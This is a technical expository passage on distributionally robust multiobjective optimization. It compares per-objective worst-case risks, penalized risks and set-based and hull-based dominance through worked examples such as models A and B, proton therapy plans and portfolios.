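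An ambiguity set can be a product even when all the objectives share the same data. Mastrogiacomo and colleagues illustrate their method with 252 daily returns of four companies, arranged in two groups of two. They measure each group's risk by its conditional value at risk at the 10% level, which is the average loss on the worst tenth of days. This equals the largest expected loss over distributions that give no day more than ten times its nominal weight. Because their ambiguity set is a product, each group has its own worst 25 or so days, even though the returns of both groups cover the same dates. The resulting vector therefore shows how badly each group can do separately, but not how badly both can do under the same distribution.

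### Measuring the pessimism

Bokrantz and Fredriksson tested how much such caution worsens a proton therapy plan for a patient with prostate cancer. One objective penalized departures from the prescribed dose in the tumour, and the other mainly penalized the dose to the rectum. The 27 scenarios comprised no error and every combination of 1 cm beam shifts along three axes. Each shift affects the dose to the tumour and the rectum at once, so the ambiguity set is joint.

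One study of tumour treatment plans compared two ways of combining two objectives, in each case minimizing the combination's worst value over the scenarios. The first was a weighted average. The second was a weighted 10-norm, which is close to the larger of the two weighted objectives, so minimizing its worst value is close to using per-objective worst cases. The 10-norm plans had slightly better worst values for each objective taken alone, but they did badly on both objectives in some scenarios, whereas the weighted-average plans did badly on at most one in any scenario. In one of the shift scenarios, the weighted-average plan covered the tumour and the 10-norm plan did not.

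The rectum lies behind the tumour, so no shift in the set can move a high dose at the front of the tumour into the rectum. Extra dose at the front therefore protects the tumour at no risk to the rectum. The averaging plan takes advantage of this and the 10-norm plan does not, which explains the difference between them. The comparison covers one patient and only approximates the per-objective method, but it shows that guarding against combinations of errors that cannot happen made the 10-norm plan worse.

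A more general measure is the robustness gap, which Krüger's thesis introduced and Krueger, Schoebel and colleagues (2023), in *The point-based robustness gap for uncertain multiobjective optimization*, later published (the first author is the same person). It is the smallest distance between the Pareto front computed from per-objective worst cases, $Y^{\mathrm{wc}}$, and the ordinary Pareto front $Y(\xi)$ of any one scenario:

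$$\vartheta=\inf_{\xi}\ \operatorname{dist}\big(Y^{\mathrm{wc}},\,Y(\xi)\big).$$

Krueger and colleagues prove that the gap is zero when each objective and each constraint has its own separate uncertain parameters. The version in the thesis also assumes that the problem is convex in the decision and that the uncertain parameters enter linearly, up to a constant. DRO meets the linearity condition because expected losses are linear in the distribution, but deep networks do not meet the convexity condition. The theorem extends a single-objective result that, under similar conditions, the best worst-case value equals the highest of the scenarios' own optimal values.

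Models A and B show that the gap can fall to zero just as the pessimism of per-objective worst cases begins to change which model is preferred. Under a common shift with r below 0.25, A is the only Pareto-optimal model, both in every scenario and by per-objective worst case. The gap is then the distance from (3 + 4r, 3 + 4r) to (3, 3), about 5.7r. Under separate shifts it is zero, as the theorem would suggest. Once r passes 0.25, the gap is zero under a common shift too, because B is now on the worst-case front and also on the ordinary front of any scenario with q below 0.25 or above 0.75. The gap is the smallest distance between fronts, so one shared point makes it zero.

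The distance between two fronts is also hard to compute, so Krüger derives bounds for convex problems. For each scenario and set of weights, one subtracts the smallest weighted sum achievable in that scenario from the smallest weighted sum of per-objective worst cases. The lowest such difference over all scenarios and weights is a lower bound on the distance. For model A, this bound is zero for every r below 0.25, because one can put all the weight on task 1 and pick the scenario that is worst for it.

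Schöbel and Zhou-Kangas measure the cost for a single solution. Their price of robustness starts from a solution x and finds the nearest one that is Pareto-optimal by per-objective worst case. Distance here is the largest difference in any nominal objective:

$$\operatorname{price}(x)=\inf_{\bar x\in X^{\mathrm{wc}}}\ \max_i\big|f_i^{\mathrm{nom}}(x)-f_i^{\mathrm{nom}}(\bar x)\big|.$$

The gain of robustness is the same kind of distance, measured between the two solutions' worst-case vectors. In the example with three scenarios, three nominally Pareto-optimal decisions that different users might prefer have prices of 2, 1.5 and 0 and gains of 2, 1 and 0. The decision with a price of zero is (2, 2), which is Pareto-optimal by both standards. According to the paper, the gain for the other two is low relative to the price, and a user who is not over-cautious would probably keep the nominal choice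 or look for a compromise.

The word "gain" can mislead, because the formula does not account for the direction of each change. The decision with a price of 2 is (2, −2), and its nearest robust alternative is (0, −2). Switching raises both nominal objectives by 2 and changes the worst-case vector from (0, 3) to (−2, 5). The formula gives a gain of 2, even though the first worst-case risk improves by 2 and the second worsens by 2.

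The price and the gain also do not depend on whether the ambiguity set is joint (a common shift) or a product (separate shifts). In both cases, for r above 0.25, replacing A with B has a price of 1 and a gain of 4r − 1. Under separate shifts, B protects against data that would give A a loss of 3 + 4r on both tasks at once. Such data cannot occur under a common shift, but the price is the same.

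## What does Pareto optimality become when each objective has its own worst case?

The per-objective worst case may describe data that cannot occur, but it gives each model a single vector of risks. Ordinary Pareto dominance can compare these vectors, which is enough to define Pareto optimality. Here $R^i(\theta)$ denotes the worst-case risk of model θ on objective i over that objective's own ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}^i$.

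Model θ₁ robustly dominates model θ₂ if $R^i(\theta_1)\le R^i(\theta_2)$ for every objective i and $R^j(\theta_1)<R^j(\theta_2)$ for at least one objective j. A model is robustly Pareto-optimal if no available model robustly dominates it. Yang and colleagues call these properties distributionally robust Pareto dominance and optimality, and define them with a penalty on shifts instead of the sets $\mathcal{U}^i$. If no shift is possible, both versions reduce to the ordinary definitions.

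### From uncertain parameters to uncertain distributions

Raith and colleagues credit the idea to Kuroiwa and Lee, who in 2012 proposed finding the worst case of each objective independently. In their setting, objective $i$ depends on the decision and on uncertain parameters $u_i$, which can lie anywhere in a known set. Fliege and Werner developed a similar approach in 2014 for convex problems. Their motivation was Harry Markowitz's portfolio model, in which an investor wants a high expected return and a low variance but has only uncertain data about both.

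La Torre and Rocca (2024), in *Distributionally robust multiobjective optimization with application to risk measure theory*, apply the idea to distributions, because probabilities also have to be estimated. They assume convex losses. Mastrogiacomo and colleagues also assume convexity, but they allow preferences other than the Pareto order and connect the subject to the theory of financial risk. Yang and colleagues do not assume convexity, so their losses can be those of neural networks, and they provide training algorithms.

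With a finite data set, a distribution over the N training examples is a list of N probabilities, which can serve as the parameter $u_i$. The newer work is needed to handle distributions over infinitely many possible data points and to train without having to compute the worst-case distribution explicitly.

### Back to an ordinary problem

The remaining problem is to minimize the deterministic vector $[R^1(\theta),\dots,R^m(\theta)]$. Weighted sums and Chebyshev scalarization apply to it as they do to any other vector of objectives, and Fliege and Werner show that standard techniques can characterize the robust Pareto front.

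Taking the worst case also preserves convexity. Suppose the loss on every data point is a convex function of θ, and take the model halfway between two others. Under any distribution in the ambiguity set, its expected loss is at most the average of theirs, which is at most the average of their worst-case risks. Its worst-case risk is therefore also at most that average. Adding a penalty on shifts preserves convexity too, because the penalty doesn't depend on θ. Since the worst-case risks are convex, every weakly robustly Pareto-optimal model minimizes some weighted sum of them.

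Mastrogiacomo and colleagues use this to trace the front for their two groups of shares. They solve the weighted-sum problem for 21 evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1 and plot the results against 500 other portfolios, all of which lie above and to the right of the front. When they group the same four shares differently, the set of achievable risk vectors is no longer convex. The method still works, because it only needs the set to be convex after adding every vector that is worse than at least one of its members.

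Convexity also limits how far the front can move. *Sensitivity to uncertainty and scalarization in robust multiobjective optimization* (Rocca, 2022) surveys bounds for uncertainty sets that grow from a nominal set at t = 0 to a full one at t = 1. For each objective, the bounds use the smallest and largest increases in worst-case value, across all decisions, when the full set replaces the nominal one. If the objectives are convex in the decision and linear in the uncertain quantity, the front rises by at least t times the smallest increase and at most t times the largest.

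The two quadratics, with targets at 0 and 2, show how this works. Suppose that θ must lie between 0 and 2, and that with probability t a target moves by up to 1 in the worst direction. A model at distance d from a target then has a worst-case risk of

$$(1-t)\,d^2+t\,(d+1)^2=d^2+t\,(2d+1).$$

The distance d is between 0 and 2, so the front rises by between t and 5t on each objective, or between 0.1 and 0.5 when t = 0.1.

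Rocca also proves that if a nominal weighted sum grows at least quadratically around a minimizer, the robust minimizer for the same weights lies within a distance proportional to √t of that minimizer. A small ambiguity set then changes the decision only slightly. No such bound holds for a choice from a short list, such as models A and B, where the preferred model changes abruptly at one radius.

### One distribution per objective

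For convex problems there is an equivalent description of robust Pareto optimality that replaces the suprema with one fixed distribution per objective. Rocca presents the version that Kuroiwa and Lee proved for uncertain parameters, and Mastrogiacomo and colleagues extend it to distributions. Under the plain Pareto order, a model $\bar\theta$ is weakly robustly Pareto-optimal if and only if there are non-negative weights $w_i$, not all zero, and permitted distributions $\bar Q^i$ such that

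$$\bar\theta\ \text{ minimizes }\ \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar Q^i}[\ell^i(\theta;\xi)]\ \text{ over }\theta,$$

$$(\bar Q^1,\dots,\bar Q^m)\ \text{ maximizes }\ \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{Q^i}[\ell^i(\bar\theta;\xi)]\ \text{ over the permitted distributions}.$$

Such a combination is called a saddle point. No other model lowers the sum under these distributions, and no other distributions raise it for this model.

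If all the weights are positive, each $\bar Q^i$ must be a worst-case distribution for its own objective. The theorem then describes the properly robustly Pareto-optimal models. For each such model, there is a number M such that any alternative that improves one worst-case risk by g worsens another by at least g/M.

The proof first uses the convexity of the worst-case risks to show that $\bar\theta$ minimizes a weighted sum of them. Each term of that sum has its own distribution, so the weighted sum of the suprema equals the supremum of the weighted sum over all combinations of distributions. A minimax theorem then allows the minimum over models and the supremum over distributions to be swapped. The theorem requires the sum to be convex in the model and concave in the uncertain quantity. Concavity is an extra assumption when parameters are uncertain, but it holds automatically for distributions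 because an expected loss is linear in the distribution.

The two quadratics again serve as an example, now with each target free to follow any distribution within 1 of its nominal position. For θ = 1.5, the worst positions are −1 for the first target and 3 for the second. Put a weight of 0.375 on the first objective and 0.625 on the second. The sum

$$0.375\,(\theta+1)^2+0.625\,(\theta-3)^2$$

is smallest at exactly θ = 1.5, as the theorem requires.

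At θ = 0 the worst case for the first objective is not unique, because the loss is the same whether the first target is −1 or 1. If the first objective has a weight of 0.9, θ = 0 minimizes the weighted sum of worst-case risks. But fixing the first target at −1 moves the minimizer to −0.6, and fixing it at 1 moves the minimizer to 1.2. The worst-case distribution that keeps the minimizer at 0 puts the target at −1 with probability 2/3 and at 1 with probability 1/3. Retraining a good model against one of its worst-case distributions may therefore make it worse.

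Mastrogiacomo and colleagues apply the theorem to portfolio choice. They show that, under suitable worst-case distributions, every asset held in an optimal portfolio makes the same weighted expected contribution at the margin, and assets left out contribute no more than that.

Without convexity, the theorem can fail even for a single objective. Suppose there are only two models. The first has a loss of 5 on source s1 and 1 on source s2, and the second has the reverse. Both have a worst-case risk of 5, so both are robustly optimal. The first model's only worst-case distribution consists entirely of s1, but the second model has a loss of 1 on s1, so there is no saddle point. With convexity, the two models could be averaged, and the average would have a loss of at most 3 on both sources, giving it a lower worst-case risk than either model.

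A robustly Pareto-optimal neural network need not be Pareto-optimal for any fixed choice of its worst-case distributions. Yang and colleagues also point out that finding those distributions can require an infinite-dimensional search, which their method avoids by using duality.

### The same vector from the theory of risk

Financial mathematicians arrived at per-objective worst cases from a different direction, by asking what properties a measure of risk ought to have. A vector-valued risk measure takes m uncertain losses and returns m numbers. It is coherent if it meets four conditions, given here for losses and the plain Pareto order:

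- Adding a fixed amount to one loss adds the same amount to that entry of the risk vector and leaves the other entries unchanged.
- If no loss is ever higher than before, no entry of the risk vector is higher.
- Multiplying all the losses by a positive number multiplies the risk vector by that number.
- The risk of a sum of two loss vectors is at most the sum of their risks, entry by entry.

Mastrogiacomo and colleagues prove that, under a technical continuity condition, every such measure is a vector of per-objective worst cases. Each entry is the largest expected value of one objective's loss over that objective's own set of distributions. The converse also holds, so minimizing a coherent risk vector is the same problem as minimizing a vector of per-objective worst cases.

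Each entry can depend only on its own loss, although none of the conditions asks for this directly. The first two conditions explain why. Convex duality expresses entry i as a supremum of weighted sums of all the losses in all scenarios. The weights cannot be negative, because a higher loss must never lower the risk. Adding a constant to any other loss j must leave entry i unchanged, so the weights on loss j add up to zero and, since none is negative, are all zero. The weights on loss i add up to one, which makes them a probability distribution.

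This is a stronger argument for per-objective worst cases than convenience. It also means that anyone who finds them too pessimistic under a common shift must reject one of the four conditions, change how vectors are ordered, or stop requiring the risk to be a single vector. Hitaj, Mastrogiacomo and colleagues (2025) take the last option in *Multiobjective stochastic problems and their connections with set-valued risk measures*, which connects a set-based version of the problem with risk measures whose values are sets.

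### Models A and B with a penalty

Yang and colleagues' definition replaces $R^i(\theta)$ with the penalized risk $R^i_\lambda(\theta)$, the largest value that the expected loss minus λ times the divergence can reach. Take the chi-squared divergence and model A, whose loss on each task is 1 on one source and 5 on the other. If the worse source makes up a share q of a task's data, the expected loss is 1 + 4q and the divergence from the nominal half-and-half mixture is 4(q − ½)². The expression to maximize is therefore

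$$1+4q-4\lambda\left(q-\tfrac12\right)^2,$$

which is largest at q = ½ + 1/(2λ), provided that this share does not exceed 1. For smaller λ the best choice is q = 1. On both tasks, the penalized risk of A is

$$R_\lambda(A)=\begin{cases}3+1/\lambda & \text{if }\lambda\ge 1,\\ 5-\lambda & \text{if }0<\lambda<1.\end{cases}$$

B has a loss of 4 on all data, so its penalized risk is always 4. A robustly dominates B when λ is above 1, the two tie at λ = 1, and B robustly dominates A when λ is below 1.

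| λ | Share q of the worse source | A's expected loss at that q | A's penalized risk | Robustly dominant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.625 | 3.5 | 3.25 | A |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4.0 | 3.5 | A |
| 1.25 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 3.8 | A |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.5 | B |

At λ = 1.25, A has lower penalized risk than B on both tasks, although the distribution that determines A's penalized risk gives it a loss of 4.6, which is higher than B's. Dominance in penalized risk therefore does not imply lower worst-case losses. The penalized risk bounds the expected loss under any distribution Q by $R_\lambda$ plus λ times the divergence of Q from P. With a chi-squared ball, B overtakes A as soon as the ball is large enough to include q = 3/4, whereas with a penalty B overtakes A only when the selected distribution has reached q = 1.

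The first line of A's formula is a case of a general one. If a loss has mean μ and variance σ² under the nominal distribution, the chi-squared penalized risk is

$$R_\lambda=\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{4\lambda}\qquad\text{whenever}\qquad \lambda\ \ge\ \frac{\mu-\ell_{\min}}{2},$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss on any data point. To see why, multiply the weight of each data point by 1 + (ℓ − μ)/(2λ). This raises the expected loss by σ²/(2λ) and costs a penalty of σ²/(4λ), which leaves a net increase of σ²/(4λ). The condition on λ ensures that no data point has a negative weight. For A, the variance is 4 and the condition is λ ≥ 1.

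Below that limit, the formula overstates the risk and can even give a model a higher value when the model improves. With λ = 0.5, it gives A a value of 5 instead of the correct 4.5. If A's loss on its better source fell from 1 to 0, the formula's value would rise to 5.625, while the true penalized risk would stay at 4.5.

The condition is fairly easy for a trained classifier to meet. Yang and colleagues set λ = 0.6 in their experiments on two image datasets and use cross-entropy, a standard classification loss that is never negative. The formula therefore holds whenever the mean loss is at most 1.2, and the penalized risk is then the mean loss plus the variance divided by 2.4. Robust dominance between such models depends only on the mean and variance of the loss for each objective.

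### A shared penalty depends on units

Penalized dominance with one λ for all objectives depends on the units of each loss, because it adds a variance to a mean, and the variance has the square of the mean's units. Ordinary Pareto dominance does not depend on units, since measuring a loss in centimetres instead of metres never changes which of two models has the lower loss.

At λ = 2, the penalized risks of A are (3.5, 3.5), so A dominates B. Multiplying the first loss by 10 without changing λ raises A's losses on task 1 to 10 and 50, and a penalty of 2 is too small to stop all the weight from moving to the worse source. A's penalized risk on task 1 is then 50 − 2 = 48, against 40 for B (4.8 against 4 in the original units), so A no longer dominates B.

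| Units, with λ = 2 | Model A | Model B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3.5, 3.5) | (4, 4) | A dominates |
| First loss multiplied by 10 | (48, 3.5) | (40, 4) | neither dominates |
| Both losses multiplied by 10 | (48, 48) | (40, 40) | B dominates |

In general, multiplying a loss by c has the same effect on the comparison as dividing λ by c:

$$\sup_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[c\,\ell]-\lambda D_f(Q\,|\,P)\big\}=c\,\sup_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\tfrac{\lambda}{c}D_f(Q\,|\,P)\Big\}.$$

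An ordinary choice, such as the base of a logarithm, can change the units. Some programs compute cross-entropy with natural logarithms and others with base 2, and the base-2 values are 1.44 times as large. If A's and B's losses were cross-entropies and λ were 1.25, switching from natural logarithms to base 2 would have the same effect as lowering λ to 0.87, and B would dominate A instead of the other way round.

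A hard ambiguity set avoids this defect because the permitted distributions don't depend on the units. Multiplying a loss by c therefore multiplies every model's worst-case risk by c and leaves the comparisons between models unchanged. This scaling property is the third condition for a coherent risk measure, and the penalized risk violates it.

Yang and colleagues' definition uses a single $\lambda$ for all objectives. In their image experiments every task uses cross-entropy, so the units at least agree. But a network that segments street images and estimates depth would have losses with no natural common unit, and the choice of $\lambda$ would partly decide which objective gets more protection. The obvious fix is to give each objective its own $\lambda_i$, in the units of its loss, and to rescale it whenever the loss is rescaled.

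### Preferences between the objectives

When loss vectors are known, a developer can compute the Pareto set first and decide on trade-offs later, because the set contains a best model for any exchange rates between the objectives. If the Pareto set is instead computed from each objective's separate worst case over a joint ambiguity set, this procedure can discard the model the developer would have wanted.

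Mastrogiacomo and colleagues collect the developer's scores in an invertible matrix M with non-negative entries and one row per score. One loss vector is at least as good as another if none of its scores is higher. (In the language of the field, the vectors z for which Mz has no negative entry form an ordering cone.) The identity matrix gives the plain Pareto order. The earlier example, in which each score was one loss plus half of the other, is the case a = 1/2 of

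$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&a\\ a&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad 0\le a<1.$$

The larger a is, the more willing the developer is to accept a higher loss on one task for a lower loss on the other.

The least upper bound of a model's loss vectors depends on this order. To find it, compute the worst case of each score over the ambiguity set, then solve for the loss vector that has those scores. For model A under a common shift of any size, the worst value of either score is 5 + a, so the least upper bound is the vector with both entries equal to

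$$\frac{5+a}{1+a}.$$

With a = 0 this is 5, the ordinary per-objective worst case. It falls to about 3.67 at a = 1/2 and approaches 3, A's nominal loss, as a approaches 1. B's vector is (4, 4) in every order, so A is the better model when a exceeds 1/3.

When each objective is scored at its own worst case, B scores better than A for every a. A developer with a = 1/2 who computes the robust Pareto set first will find only B in it, and so cannot choose A when applying preferences later.

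The conflict does not arise if the ambiguity set is a product set or if each score depends on only one loss. In all other cases, people can rely on the robust Pareto set only if they have no views about trade-offs beyond the plain Pareto order, or if they want protection from each loss separately.

The right order reduces the pessimism but doesn't remove it. A's first score is worst when all the data come from s2, and its second is worst when all the data come from s1, so the bound still combines two shifts that cannot occur together. The saddle-point theorem still holds, but each score now requires a separate distribution for every loss, so there are m² distributions instead of m.

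The method also works only when there are exactly as many independent scores as objectives. With three objectives and four non-redundant scores, a set of loss vectors may have many minimal upper bounds but no least one. When that happens, the worst case is again a set. *Cone ordering in distributionally robust optimization with set-valued probabilities* (La Torre, Mendivil and Rocca, 2026) uses ordering cones to compare whole sets. One set ranks no higher than another if each member of the first is at or below some member of the second.

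## How can models be compared when one shift affects every objective?

A comparison that respects the link between losses under a common shift has to consider every loss vector the model can produce. For a model θ and an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$, these vectors form the set

$$L(\theta)=\Big\{\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell^1(\theta;\xi)],\dots,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell^m(\theta;\xi)]\big)\ :\ Q\in\mathcal{U}\Big\}.$$

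Ehrgott, Ide and Schoebel (2014), in *Minmax robustness for multi-objective optimization problems*, proposed comparing such sets directly. In their definition, θ₁ dominates θ₂ if every vector in L(θ₁) has a counterpart in L(θ₂) that is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one:

$$L(\theta_1)\subseteq L(\theta_2)-\big(\mathbb{R}^m_+\setminus\{0\}\big).$$

So for every shift that θ₁ might face, there is some shift under which θ₂ does worse. A model is Pareto-optimal by set-based comparison ("robust efficient" in the literature) if no available model dominates it in this way. Ide, Köbis and colleagues (2014) point out in *The relationship between multi-objective robustness concepts and set-valued optimization* that this comparison uses only the upper ends of the sets, and they call it a rather pessimistic choice for people who want to hedge against the worst case.

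### Models A and B once more

If the share of source s1 in the shared data can be anything from 0 to 1, model A's loss vectors form the line segment from (5, 1) to (1, 5), and model B's only loss vector is (4, 4). B does not dominate A, because A never has a loss of 4 or more on both tasks. A does not dominate B either, because A's loss on the first task can reach 5. Both models are therefore Pareto-optimal.

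A dominates B while the share stays within 0.25 of its nominal value. If the share can move further, set-based comparison ranks neither model above the other, whereas comparing per-objective worst cases now ranks B above A. Leaving the choice open solves a problem from the previous section, because a developer who would trade one loss against the other can still pick A, and a developer with a firm limit of 4 on each loss can still pick B.

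The definition allows the two models to be compared under different shifts. For example, a mirror image of A with losses (4.9, 0.9) on s1 and (0.9, 4.9) on s2 dominates A, because each of its loss vectors is slightly better than one of A's. Yet on s1 its task 1 loss is 4.9, while A's is 1. Allowing such comparisons makes sense if nothing is known about which distribution will occur, but it would be a poor rule for someone who thinks s1 is much more likely than s2.

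Eichfelder and Quintana (2022) note in *Set-based Robust Optimization of Uncertain Multiobjective Problems via Epigraphical Reformulations* that set-based comparison reduces to ordinary worst-case risk when there is only one objective. When each objective shifts separately, it reduces to comparing per-objective worst cases. When all objectives share a shift, it generally keeps more models than the per-objective comparison does. Hitaj and colleagues prove that any model that is weakly Pareto-optimal by per-objective worst case remains so under set-based comparison.

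It can also distinguish models whose per-objective worst cases are the same. For example, a model that can produce (1, 5) or (5, 1) dominates one that can produce (2, 5) or (5, 2), although both have a per-objective worst case of (5, 5).

### Scenarios and mixtures of scenarios

Whether scenarios can mix makes a difference when there are several objectives, although the example of fog, snow and darkness showed that it makes none when there is only one.

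A model C has losses of (2.5, 2.5) on all data. If the data must come entirely from s1 or entirely from s2, A's possible loss vectors are (1, 5) and (5, 1). C does not dominate A, because in each case A has a lower loss on one task. If mixtures are possible, an equal mix of the two sources also gives A losses of (3, 3), and C then dominates A. C beats A on both tasks whenever s1's share is between 37.5% and 62.5%.

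Mixtures count against A because they add vectors to A's set, and each of C's vectors has to beat only one vector in that set. Bokrantz and Fredriksson use this in a stricter notion called convex hull efficiency, where the convex hull of a set is all weighted averages of its members. A model is Pareto-optimal by hull-based comparison if no other model has all its vectors below points in the convex hull of the first model's set. Their Proposition 5.1 shows that this is exactly set-based comparison when an adversary may choose any probability distribution over the scenarios.

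The proof has two steps. First, each distribution over scenarios gives a weighted average of the scenarios' loss vectors, so all the distributions together give the convex hull. Second, checking the challenger's loss vector in each scenario also covers its mixtures. If each of these vectors lies below a point in a convex set, then a mixture of the vectors lies below the same mixture of the points, which is also in the set.

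Every model that is Pareto-optimal under the hull-based notion is also Pareto-optimal under set-based comparison, but the hull-based notion may exclude some models that set-based comparison keeps. For example, A can be compared with two models, B and C, that each have a constant loss c on both tasks for all data, with c = 4 for B and c = 2.5 for C.

| What counts as possible for A | (c, c) dominates A | Neither dominates | A dominates (c, c) |
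|---|---|---|---|
| s1 alone or s2 alone | c ≤ 1 | 1 < c < 5 | c ≥ 5 |
| Any mixture, the same for both tasks | c < 3 | 3 ≤ c < 5 | c ≥ 5 |
| Each task's own worst case | c < 5 | c = 5 (a tie) | c > 5 |

The appropriate row depends on who bears the losses. Suppose s1 and s2 are two types of medical scanner. A hospital that owns one type gets losses of (1, 5) or (5, 1) from A, never (3, 3). A company that runs the model for many hospitals gets some average of the two.

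In DRO, taking the convex hull of L(θ) usually adds nothing, because the ambiguity set is usually convex. Balls based on f-divergences or Wasserstein distances, for example, contain every mixture of any two distributions in them. Expected loss is linear in the distribution, so the loss vector of a mixture is the same mixture of the two loss vectors, and L(θ) already contains the line segment between any two of its members. This holds for neural networks too, because the argument requires no assumption about how the expected loss depends on θ.

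The distinction remains when the ambiguity set is not convex. This happens, for example, when the set is a short list of distributions that cannot be mixed, or when either a system's depth sensor or its camera may fail, but never both.

### Checking dominance with weighted sums

Convexity also gives a practical test. Let $h_\theta(w)$ be the worst-case weighted sum of a model's losses,

$$h_\theta(w)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell^i(\theta;\xi)].$$

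If L(θ₂), together with everything below it, is closed and convex, then θ₁ is at least as good as θ₂ by set-based comparison exactly when $h_{\theta_1}(w)\le h_{\theta_2}(w)$ for all non-negative weights w. Hitaj and colleagues take this result from Johannes Jahn and build their analysis on it. Putting all the weight on one objective gives that objective's worst case, so set-based dominance is harder to achieve than per-objective dominance. It adds a condition for every other choice of weights.

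For a chi-squared ball of small enough radius ρ, the test needs only means and covariances. With two objectives,

$$h_\theta(w)=w_1\mu_1+w_2\mu_2+\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{w_1^2\sigma_1^2+w_2^2\sigma_2^2+2c\,w_1w_2\sigma_1\sigma_2},$$

with the means, standard deviations and correlation c as before. For A this is 3 + 2√ρ |w₁ − w₂| if the weights add up to 1. The value for B is 4 and for C it is 2.5. With equal weights A's two losses cancel out and its value is 3 whatever the radius, so B can never dominate A. C is below A for all weights and always dominates it.

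Hitaj and colleagues reduce the test to a single number. They subtract the candidate model's worst-case weighted sum from another model's and take the maximum difference over all weights. If this maximum is negative, the other model dominates the candidate. With A as the candidate and ρ = 1, the maximum is 1 for B and −0.5 for C, so C dominates A.

The test gives the answer for mixtures even when mixtures cannot occur. If the data must come entirely from s1 or entirely from s2, the worst-case weighted sums of A are the same as before, so the test wrongly indicates that C dominates A. Any method based only on worst-case weighted sums has this limitation.

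### Solutions that scalarization cannot find

To find robust solutions one usually picks a scalarizing function u and minimizes its worst value over the scenarios:

$$\min_x\ \max_s\ u\big(f(x;s)\big).$$

The decision x has loss vector f(x; s) in scenario s. A function u is strictly increasing if it rises whenever all the losses rise, and strongly increasing if it rises whenever one loss rises and none falls. When losses are known, convex functions and weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal solution of a convex problem. Bokrantz and Fredriksson show with two small examples that these methods can miss some Pareto-optimal solutions under uncertainty.

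In their Example 4.2, the decision x is a number between 0 and 1, and its loss vectors are weighted averages of the two columns below. Every loss is linear in x, so this is a simple convex problem.

| Scenario | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 4) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | (4, 1) | (2, 0) |

No other decision dominates x = 0. In scenario 2, any other x has losses (1 + x, 1 + x), both above 1, while every loss vector of x = 0 contains a 1. But x = 0 does not minimize the worst value of any strictly increasing convex function. The worst losses for x = 1 are (2, 2), which are lower on both objectives than (2.5, 2.5), the average of the x = 0 losses (1, 4) and (4, 1). A convex function is no higher at the average of two points than at the worse of the two, so its worst value is always higher for x = 0 than for x = 1.

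Minimizing the worst value of a nonconvex function can give x = 0. One such function is the smaller of the two losses, whose worst value, 1 + x, is lowest at x = 0. This function would suit someone who has two backup systems, needs only one to work, and so prefers (1, 4) to (2, 2). The same average is also why x = 0 fails hull-based comparison. If scenarios 1 and 3 can mix, x = 0 can produce (2.5, 2.5), and x = 1 then dominates x = 0.

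Example 5.8 concerns a solution that hull-based comparison does not rule out. The example has three basic decisions, called F, G and H here, and allows any weighted average of them.

| Scenario | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 4) | (0, 6) | (3, 2.5) |
| 2 | (4, 4) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (4, 2) | (2.5, 3) | (6, 0) |

Let g and h be the shares of G and H in a decision. The decision's second loss in scenario 1 is 4 + 2g − 1.5h, and its first loss in scenario 3 is 4 − 1.5g + 2h. These add up to 8 + 0.5(g + h), so at least one of them exceeds 4 unless the decision is F. F's losses never exceed 4, so no other decision dominates F, even when mixtures of scenarios are allowed.

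Yet F does not minimize the worst case of any weighted sum of the two losses. When the weights add up to 1, F's worst weighted sum is always 4, because of scenario 2. H's is at most 3 if the first objective has at most half the weight, and G's is at most 3 otherwise. F does minimize the worst case of the larger of the two losses, which is a convex but not linear function of them. That worst case is 4 for F and above 4 for every other decision.

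Letting the adversary mix the scenarios doesn't change this, because the worst weighted sum over mixtures equals the worst over single scenarios. A developer who trains models for many weightings, each against the worst common shift, can therefore miss robust solutions even when the problem is convex.

Hitaj and colleagues show that, under convexity and some regularity conditions, any model that is weakly Pareto-optimal in the set-based sense is also weakly Pareto-optimal in an ordinary problem with more objectives. Those objectives are every expected loss under each of finitely many permitted distributions, and they take the place of a single weighted sum. For F, scenarios 1 and 3 are enough. Half the second loss in scenario 1 plus half the first loss in scenario 3 equals 4 + 0.25(g + h), which only F minimizes.

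Bokrantz and Fredriksson collect the general results as follows.

| Kind of solution | Functions whose minimizers are always of this kind | Functions that can find every solution of this kind | In convex problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal, losses known | strongly increasing | strictly increasing and convex | linear functions are enough |
| Pareto-optimal by set-based comparison | strongly increasing | strictly increasing | convex functions can miss some (Example 4.2) |
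| Pareto-optimal by hull-based comparison | strongly increasing and convex | strictly increasing and convex | linear functions can miss some (Example 5.8) |

The result in the third column is limited because its proof uses a function that no one can write down before finding the solution. Bokrantz and Fredriksson construct this function from the solution's loss vectors, and it measures how far a vector lies outside the region below those loss vectors.

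They also prove that hull-based comparison is the limit for convex methods. Suppose one defines dominance by first enlarging the incumbent's set with a rule that turns closed and bounded sets into closed and bounded sets. If the rule keeps every solution that survives hull-based comparison, and convex functions can find every solution it keeps, then the rule is equivalent to hull-based comparison.

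The table can be interpreted in terms of preferences. If a person judges each model by its worst scenario, using a score that always improves when a loss falls, their favourite model is Pareto-optimal by set-based comparison. If they are also risk-averse, so that each further reduction in a loss is worth less than the one before, the score is convex and their favourite is Pareto-optimal by hull-based comparison too. Neither argument applies to someone who judges models by average performance.

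The choice of scalarization also matters more when losses are uncertain. In a convex problem without uncertainty, weighted sums and weighted p-norms (which move from the weighted sum towards the largest weighted loss as p increases) can all reach the same Pareto-optimal solutions, given suitable weights. Under uncertainty, each can reach solutions that the others miss, as the proton therapy plans suggested.

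### Ordering cones and set-valued risk

Between c = 3 and c = 5 in the earlier table, comparison under a common shift does not rank A against a model with constant losses. Information about the developer's preferences can narrow this gap. The cone orderings of La Torre and colleagues compare two sets by the rule

$$A\le_C B\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad A\subseteq B-C,$$

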